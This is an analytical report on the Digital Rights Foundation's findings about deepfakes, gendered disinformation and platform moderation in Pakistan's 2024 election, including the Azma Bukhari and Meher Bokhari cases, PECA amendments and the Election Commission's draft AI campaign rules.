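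DRF used a design closer to this at the previous general election, in 2018, when it analysed 43,372 comments on the Facebook pages of 43 women politicians from seven parties, as Dawn reported. It found that women were more likely to receive personal comments, while abuse of men focused on their political views. Repeating that study in 2024 would have allowed a comparison between the two elections.

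The press release also gives no separate count of AI-generated posts. The 62 remaining posts include a generative AI category, but a sexualised deepfake of a politician could just as well be counted among the 163 posts of gendered disinformation. The sample could therefore contain very few AI fakes or quite a lot.

Even so, DRF wrote of "a rise" in TFGBV and in deepfake visuals used against women. Dawn's *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* reports that DRF's 2024 helpline report also described a surge in gendered disinformation and AI-generated images of women politicians and journalists around the election. The helpline's monthly totals do not clearly show this. Complaints rose from 190 in October 2023 to 260 in January 2024, then fell in the month of the vote. But the totals cover every kind of complaint, and a few dozen attacks on prominent women could easily be too few to visibly change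 them. A rise is plausible given how cheap the tools had become, but DRF's published figures do not measure it.

### What the parties spent

PTI spent almost half of the PKR 54 million (about 190,000 US dollars), more than thirty times as much as PML-N, which makes sense for a party that had moved its campaign online. The itemised sums fall about PKR 4 million short of the total. Rounding could explain about half of this gap, so DRF probably included some parties that the press release does not list.

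The spending figures are more reliable than the sample of posts because anyone can check them in Meta's public library of political advertisements. But they cover only two platforms, since Meta was the only company to disclose what parties had spent. Dad pointed out in her article for The News that YouTube's transparency centre has no data on political advertisements in Pakistan. PML-N may have advertised heavily on other platforms. DRF also counted spending by accounts that supported a party, so some of the money may have come from sympathisers the party did not control.

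### How well did platforms enforce their rules?

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) sharply criticized platforms' content moderation, meaning how they enforce their own rules. In its press release, DRF acknowledged that the companies had comprehensive election policies but found that they were not ready to apply them in Pakistan and other South Asian countries. It also found a significant disparity between how they handled violations there and in the Global North, the richer countries of Europe and North America. A shorter notice, DRF's *DRF highlights disinformation on platforms during 2024 elections in new report* (2024), concludes that platforms failed to moderate content adequately.

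The figures in the press release do not establish this. They do not show how many of the 225 posts DRF or anyone else reported, how many the platforms removed, or how long removal took. There is no comparable sample from a European or American election. The 225 posts show that harmful content got onto the platforms, which would happen even under good moderation. The press release includes no reply from any of the companies.

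Dad told Reuters in 2023 that DRF used to have a direct line to Twitter, now X, for urgent cases, such as false accusations of blasphemy that could put a woman in danger. After Elon Musk bought the company and cut its staff, DRF struggled to get replies. Other platforms gave DRF better access. It took part in Meta's "trusted partner" roundtable in November 2023 and raised the use of deepfakes against journalists and public figures. In January, its helpline team began using a new TikTok portal to pass on complaints.

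Meta supported DRF's training and gave it privileged access while DRF was assessing Meta's conduct. DRF reported the support in its newsletters, but the press release for the study does not mention it. There is no sign that this made DRF's findings more lenient, since DRF criticised Facebook and Instagram along with the other platforms, and its one favourable finding about Meta concerns a public advertising library.

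Language also makes moderation harder. Khurshid (2025), in *Gendered Disinformation*, an article for DRF's e-magazine, reports that abusive posts in Urdu and regional languages get past the platforms' systems. Some users write Urdu in Latin letters to evade filters. Afzaal and colleagues add that automated tools often miss the nuances of gendered abuse, and that X's ranking of posts by engagement favours sensational content. Their case study analysed 565 posts responding to a woman journalist who had blamed a far-right religious party for a fatal mob attack in May 2024. It compared these with responses to a male journalist who wrote about the same incident, which is a better test for gendered abuse than a collection of harmful posts. However, the study covers a single case from after the election, and does not show how X would have treated the same abuse in another country.

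### The attacks on Meher Bokhari

Meher Bokhari, a presenter on ARY News, became a target a few days after the vote. According to Pakistan Press Foundation (2024), it began on 11 February, when PML-N announced that Waseem Qadir, who had won a Lahore seat as an independent, had joined the party. Bokhari reposted a message that placed personal dignity above loyalty to the vote. An account previously associated with the PML-N politician Rana Sanaullah then shared an old interview clip hinting that she was involved in media manipulation. She responded with old pictures of Sanaullah after a kidnapping and a provocative caption about his election defeat, but later deleted the post.

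More than fifty users then attacked her with vulgar and sexist comments and with manipulated images and videos. Amir Mateen, a male presenter who had also criticised PML-N, received many abusive comments too, but the Pakistan Press Foundation mentions no manipulated images of him.

The Network of Women Journalists for Digital Rights, which DRF runs, condemned the attacks in *NWJDR condemns the use of technology-facilitated gender-based violence* (2024), a statement signed by more than sixty people, including Dad and Seerat Khan. On several platforms, the network had found Bokhari's pictures, intimate images and AI-doctored images circulating without her consent, along with sexualised abuse. It blamed PML-N supporters and asked the authorities to act on complaints. It also named other journalists who had been attacked, including Maria Memon, Benazir Shah and a male journalist, Hamid Mir. DRF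 posted the statement on 19 February, but Dawn had already reported it on 14 February in *Online attacks on women journalists condemned* (2024).

Two organisations separately reported manipulated pictures of Bokhari, so there is good reason to believe the pictures existed. It is less certain that AI produced them, because the network did not explain how it had recognised AI, and the Pakistan Press Foundation mentioned only manipulation, which can also be done with ordinary editing software. It is also unclear whether PML-N had any part in the campaign. The attackers sided with the party, but neither organisation presented evidence that its leaders had organised them.

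In DRF's sample, PML-N women were targeted more often than women from any other party, while PML-N supporters were themselves abusing women journalists. DRF's party figures count only the targets of posts, so they cannot show which party's supporters posted the most attacks.

### Later fakes and the Azma Bukhari case

In March 2025, DRF published a separate report on the subject, *Gendered Disinformation During Elections in Pakistan* (2025). By then fakes of women politicians had become a regular part of Pakistani politics, and many were not explicit. An AFP report in Arab News, *Deepfakes weaponized to target Pakistan’s women leaders* (2024), describes a fake video of the Balochistan lawmaker Meena Majeed hugging the province's male chief minister. Khurshid mentions a similar picture of the PTI politician Zartaj Gul hugging a colleague, which got 29,100 likes and 12,000 shares on Facebook.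 After Maryam Nawaz shook hands with the president of the United Arab Emirates in January 2025, deepfakes showed the two hugging instead.

A faked hug can damage a woman politician in Pakistan, though it would hardly hurt a politician in many other countries. People in Pakistan often tie a woman's status to her family's "honour", and relatives kill hundreds of people every year for supposedly violating it. A platform that looks only for nudity would miss such a fake. The damage is also harder to undo than that of a false boycott announcement, which a candidate can refute by standing for election.

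The best-known victim of a sexualised deepfake is Azma Bukhari of PML-N, the information minister of Punjab. Someone placed her face on an Indian actor's body in a video that spread quickly on social media. She told AFP that she was "shattered", and she went quiet for days before going to court. Accounts of the 2024 vote often mention the video, but it was not an election fake. Bukhari's petition dates the post to 24 July, more than five months after polling day, according to 24 News HD's *LHC disposes of Azma Bokhari's fake video case after FIA's report*. The petition alleges that the PTI activist Falak Javed shared the video on X and that hundreds of users then spread it.

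Few victims reach court. Khurshid reports that the Federal Investigation Agency, which then handled online crime, received 1,200 complaints about deepfakes in 2023 and investigated only 12. Bukhari's case moved slowly despite her advantages as a minister. In 2025 the Lahore High Court closed her petition and told the agency to report on its investigation every two weeks. In April 2026 the court granted bail to Javed and another suspect, according to Dawn's *Lahore High Court grants bail to Falak Javed* (2026). By November, Bukhari faced arrest warrants in the case. The High Court halted them and suspended an order for her to appear in person, according to Dunya News' *LHC suspends Azma Bokhari's appearance order, halts arrest warrants* (2026).

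## What does DRF want done about synthetic media in elections, and how well does its case hold up?

About a month before the vote, DRF's director, Nighat Dad, made the organisation's case about synthetic media in a press article, *The deepfake elections are here* (Dad, 2024). She argued that many Pakistanis could not tell synthetic media from real recordings and that a disclaimer did not solve the problem. She expected parties' heavy use of AI to erode trust in information generally, and wrote that deepfakes could "eventually affect the results of elections". The article proposes no rules, and DRF's demands are in other documents, which mostly deal with platforms, shutdowns and speech laws.

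### Labels and consent

Dad's doubts about voters rest on how Pakistanis use the internet. She wrote that in countries with low digital literacy, TikTok, Facebook and YouTube can be all that people use online and their main source of news. Dawn's figures support her, showing that Pakistan had 58 million broadband users in 2018 and 129 million in November 2023, so more than half had come online since the previous election. Amber Rahim Shamsi, who directs a journalism centre in Karachi, told the paper that her team had held workshops for 800 students at 13 universities and found that they still could not separate fact from propaganda. Voters with less education probably find it at least as hard. However, Shamsi was talking about propaganda in general, and recognising a cloned voice is a different skill.

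PTI's Jibran Ilyas responded in the same article that the party had labelled Imran Khan's December speech and that people could tell the voice was not real. He was right about the label, but the voice-clone experiment makes it doubtful that people could tell.

Some deepfakes do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. In a report carried by Dunya News, Dad said that people may question a woman's integrity even if they can tell a deepfake from a real image. A caption can tell viewers that a sexualised picture is fake, but the picture still humiliates its target. This is Dad's strongest argument against relying on labels, though it applies much more to the abuse of women politicians and journalists than to Khan's speeches.

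Unlike the subjects of most deepfakes, Khan also apparently wanted his voice cloned. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told VOA that the case highlights "how important consent is to its legitimacy". Dawn's *Deepfakes, real resistance* presented the AI version of Khan as proof that the state could no longer silence its opponents by banning them. Dad wrote that the December speech had raised questions about whether it was appropriate for Khan to address a rally from prison. She did not explain the objection, and it fits poorly with DRF's defence of political speech elsewhere. It is hard to see why a clearly labelled synthetic voice may not deliver a prisoner's message if a lawyer may read it aloud.

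A dispute about an article in The Economist shows why consent can be hard to establish. The magazine published it under Khan's name in January 2024. According to Dad, Khan later claimed that AI had written it, and his party's media team then said he had written it himself. Perhaps he supplied the ideas and software turned them into prose, but readers could not know.

The dispute matters for the speeches too, because outsiders mainly had the party's word that Khan had approved them. Since Khan and his team publicly disagreed about a written article, the team's assurance is fairly weak evidence that he had approved every sentence of a script that someone else had expanded from his notes. This does not show that he objected to any of it. Politicians routinely put their names to text written by other people, and Dad does not report that Khan rejected the article's content. She asked whether publications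 could tell if AI had written an opinion piece, but it would be more useful for editors to confirm that the named author had approved the final text.

Dad later criticised PTI more harshly, telling Chaudhary (2024) in *From manipulation to the ballot box* that "common people in Pakistan were the victims" of the party's disinformation. Chaudhary quotes her after describing fake images of Khan in prison and a TikTok clip of a supposed rally behind bars, viewed more than two million times, but does not show that PTI made them. Dad's accusation fits the unlabelled AI picture that Khan's account posted in May 2023, but not the captioned December speech, at least as far as the voice is concerned. The victory speech is harder to judge because PTI labelled the voice but used it to make a doubtful claim about the result.

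### Did the fakes change how people voted?

Dad said in Dawn on 4 January 2024 that online disinformation had already swayed voters in Pakistan and that synthetic media would make this easier. Neither this report nor her own article cites a study to support the claim.

Later research suggests that deepfakes disrupted the 2024 elections less than many people had feared. Van Damme (2025), in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, concluded that the expected "deepfake election" did not happen. People mostly used generative AI for entertainment, satire and saving effort. Citing a 2025 study by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, Van Damme wrote that established sources of disinformation, such as elites and mainstream media, had a greater impact.

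Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier had already called such fears overblown in 2023. They argued that demand limits the spread of false stories more than supply does, so cheaper production need not mean more influence. They added that whether a story fits what people already believe often matters more than how realistic it is.

An experiment by Hameleers, which Van Damme also describes, supports the second argument. Dutch participants watched manipulated videos in which a conservative politician appeared to give a radical anti-immigration speech. On average, they found deepfakes less credible than "cheapfakes", videos altered with ordinary editing. In Pakistan, too, an old clip of Nawaz Sharif drew more views than most of the AI fakes.

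This research only partly addresses Dad's argument, however. Van Damme's country studies cover Namibia, Ecuador, Germany and Singapore, and most academic work on deepfakes comes from richer countries. The Dutch experiment also measured whether people believed a video, while the boycott fakes were meant to keep a party's own supporters at home. A supporter who believed for one day that a boycott call came from Khan could obey it without changing any political opinion.

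Pakistan's Center for Excellence in Journalism, which Shamsi directed in 2024, takes a more alarmed view in *Can Facts Survive AI?* (2026). It says AI-led misinformation is already "transforming the digital landscape" in times of conflict and crisis. According to the report, the fact-checking project iVerify Pakistan analysed 1,026 potentially false claims between December 2023 and November 2025, a period that includes the election and the 2025 conflict with India, and investigated 513 in depth. But fact-checkers choose claims that look suspicious or important, and the number they check cannot show how many people believed a claim or changed their vote.

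The election result cannot settle the question either. PTI's independents won more seats than any party, but this does not show that the boycott fakes failed, because nobody knows how many seats they would have won without the fakes, and the official count is disputed. Low turnout in PTI areas would be just as hard to interpret, because the authorities cut mobile service on election day, bombs had gone off the day before, and PTI's supporters had to find unfamiliar symbols on the ballot. Fortune (2024) reported both Khan's AI speeches and his side's plurality, but this does not show that the speeches caused the plurality.

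The five PTI boycott fakes had just over a million recorded views on X, and VOA puts the electorate at 128 million. Even if every view had come from a different voter, the clips would have reached less than 1% of the electorate on X. Copies on Facebook and WhatsApp may have reached many more people. A fake about one candidate could also matter locally, since an average constituency had fewer than half a million voters and a few thousand votes can decide a close race. A survey asking people which clips they had seen and whether they had voted would have been much more informative than view counts.

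The erosion of trust that Dad predicted is also difficult to measure. VOA cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Pakistanis said they did not believe elections were honest, but the military's influence and earlier disputes are enough to explain much of that distrust. Still, Dad's concern has some experimental support. Van Damme cites work by Weikmann and colleagues suggesting that exposure to deepfakes makes people less confident that they can recognise falsehoods.

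Public warnings about deepfakes can add to the problem, because once people know that recordings can be faked, a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine one. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend." DRF's advice on spotting fakes therefore needs to help people confirm real recordings as well.

### What DRF asks for

Before the election, DRF urged parties to include six digital rights issues in their manifestos: oversight of the state's online powers, internet access, civil liberties, AI, the technology industry and digital literacy. On AI, it asked for an ethics committee with members from civil society, universities and business to write guidelines for the state's use of AI, including facial recognition and surveillance of social media. DRF did not ask for labels on campaign deepfakes or a rule on consent in this agenda, even though Dad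 complained that politicians using AI had "no accountability".

DRF also published articles with more specific proposals, but these came from the writers and the people they interviewed. Khalid warned in *Election Illusions* in November 2023 that AI could mislead voters and worsen abuse of women and transgender politicians. Shehzadi Rai, a transgender member of Karachi's municipal council, told Khalid that she had received a fake nude picture of herself on WhatsApp and feared for her career if such images spread.

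Khalid's article also recommends, on a security specialist's advice, that people practise with tools such as FaceForensics++, a research collection of manipulated face videos. This would not have helped anyone judge the fake recording of Khan. The other two articles are Azeem (2023), in *Pakistan Elections 2023*, and Mazhar, in *When Reality is Manufactured*, which appeared after the vote.

| Addressed to | Request | Made by |
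|---|---|---|
| Parties | Commit to digital rights in manifestos | DRF |
| Platforms | Moderate content in regional languages and protect women and marginalised groups | DRF |
| Platforms | Put more resources into Pakistan and disclose what they remove and why | Shmyla Khan, a researcher, in Azeem |
| Election Commission | Work with non-profits against AI-driven disinformation | Khalid |
| Election Commission | Set a social media policy before elections and apply it equally to all parties | Shabbir Sarwar, an academic, in Azeem |
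| The state | End arbitrary shutdowns, pass a data protection law, repeal criminal defamation and Section 37 of PECA, and fund digital literacy | DRF |
| The state | Adopt AI rules that protect free expression, with independent oversight | Asad Baig, of Media Matters for Democracy, in Mazhar |

DRF's request for moderation in regional languages comes from *Violation Even After Death* (2026), its September 2026 case study of AI-generated TikTok videos that sensationalised the murder of a seven-year-old girl. The case did not involve an election, but Azeem's article shows that people were making the same complaint about language before the 2024 vote. Dad also discussed civil society's dealings with large technology companies at the Mozilla Festival in Spain in the autumn of 2026, according to DRF's *October 2026* (2026).

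Shmyla Khan wanted platforms to moderate more, but warned against giving them too much power over political content. A company that removes more posts in a language it understands poorly will also remove more legitimate ones. If it published its decisions, outsiders could find some of these mistakes, so it makes sense that she demanded disclosure as well as moderation.

### Why DRF opposes a law against false information

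The National Assembly passed a bill amending PECA on 23 January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 28 January, according to The Friday Times' *Speech Police Is Here* (2025). A new Section 26A made it a crime to spread "false or fake information" that could cause "fear, panic, or unrest", as a law journal at LUMS, a university in Lahore, explains. The maximum prison sentence is three years, according to Amnesty International.

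The amendment also created the Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority, which can remove content it considers unlawful or offensive and suspend platforms that do not comply. Critics quoted in The News' *Peca amendments make bad law worse, say digital rights activists* (2025) objected that government-appointed tribunals would hear cases and that the law bypassed the high courts.

In The News' *Digital gag order*, Dad called the amendments "a powerful tool to suppress dissent under the guise of fighting misinformation." She also doubted that defendants would get a timely hearing, since the Supreme Court already had a large backlog. In *Peca's protection plan*, she advised readers to think twice before posting or sharing anything, to protect their voice rather than out of fear. But people who follow this advice will still publish less.

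The wording of Section 26A gives her good reason to worry. A policy paper reported by thenews.pk found that the section does not clearly define false information, and warned that the authorities could use it against satire, criticism or journalism. The offence is also a poor fit for election deepfakes like those of 2024. It could miss the best-known fakes of that election, such as a forged boycott call, which is false but may not cause fear, panic or unrest. It could still cover allegations of vote-rigging like those that preceded the block on X, because they could easily cause unrest and officials with an interest in the result might be the ones to declare them false.

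Three days before the vote, Bolo Bhi, another Pakistani digital rights group, had published a legal analysis of this problem by student lawyers at TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado. They tested Pakistan's broadcasting law and an earlier proposal to amend PECA against two standards. Pakistan's Constitution allows only reasonable restrictions on speech that go no further than their purpose demands. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires restrictions to be clearly set out in law and necessary for a narrow aim. The lawyers found the definitions of disinformation too broad and vague to meet either standard. Their report predates the 2025 amendment, but the objection also applies to Section 26A.

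DRF's opposition to PECA would not necessarily leave victims without protection. PECA's cyberstalking provision also bans sharing someone's pictures or videos without consent in a harmful way, according to Aaj News' *Deepfakes weaponised to target Pakistan's women leaders*. Repealing criminal defamation, as DRF wants, would leave that provision in place. Azma Bukhari, the minister targeted by a sexualised deepfake, wants stronger law and better-trained investigators, and DRF also mentions building up law enforcement's capacity in its agenda. The authorities investigated few of the deepfake complaints they received in 2023, so the lack of investigation seems to be a bigger problem than gaps in the law.

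Parliament could write a narrower rule for elections, such as a ban on knowingly fabricating a candidate's withdrawal or a party's boycott call, with or without AI. This rule would cover the Raja clip and the old footage of Sharif, and courts could easily check the facts by asking the candidate or party. DRF's manifesto agenda contains no such proposal, so it is much clearer which laws DRF opposes than which deepfake law it would accept.

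### The Election Commission's draft rules

In 2024 the Election Commission extended its code of conduct to digital media and influencers for the first time, but gave parties no guidance on the responsible use of technology, as Dawn reported that January. By early 2026 it was revising its media code to deal with AI. It had also asked the government for a law requiring labels on AI-generated material, including information about its origin, according to Arizona State University's *Country Profile* (2026). International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, prepared the profile with the commission.

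The commission published draft rules in October 2026 and invited comments until 20 November. Geo News' *ECP warns political parties against using AI, deepfakes to deceive voters* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- Parties and candidates would have to label campaign material that AI had generated or substantially altered.
- Robocalls and messages in a cloned voice would have to disclose this at the beginning.
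- Parties would have to keep records of all their AI content and give the commission details on request.
- Parties could not use bots to create fake trends or engagement.
- Parties and media could not use deepfakes to create "false, derogatory or defamatory" likenesses or statements of candidates, officials, judges or members of the armed forces.
- Media organisations and platforms would have to remove or relabel misleading or undisclosed AI content when a regulator told them to.

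These rules would have allowed a clearly labelled speech like Khan's, provided it did not misrepresent him. The records could also have helped the commission check how PTI turned his notes into a script. But a party whose workers face arrest may have good reason not to give the state details of everything it produces. The draft would have done less about the boycott clips, because fact-checkers never established who made them. The rules also bind parties' supporters, but the authorities would first have to identify whoever ran an anonymous account.

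The ban on derogatory deepfakes is more troubling for free expression. In Geo News' wording, a likeness need only be derogatory, so the ban could cover an obviously satirical and fully labelled video of a general. The Express Tribune's *ECP proposes rule amendments to curb AI misuse during polls* (2026) says the media version covers content "intended to ridicule" such people. The Election Commission of Pakistan (2026) has restricted such speech before. The code it issued in January for a Lahore by-election forbids parties from spreading any opinion that ridicules the judiciary or the armed forces.

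The draft also gives monitoring duties to the authority that the 2025 PECA amendment created. Officials would have to decide which recordings were AI-generated, which fact-checkers could not always do. Fayyaz Hussain of Geo Fact Check told Mazhar that audio is particularly hard to verify because there is often no original to compare it with. A regulator could therefore mistake a genuine leaked recording for a fake in the last days of a campaign and order a platform to remove it or label it as AI-generated. Voters might not learn of the mistake until after they had voted.
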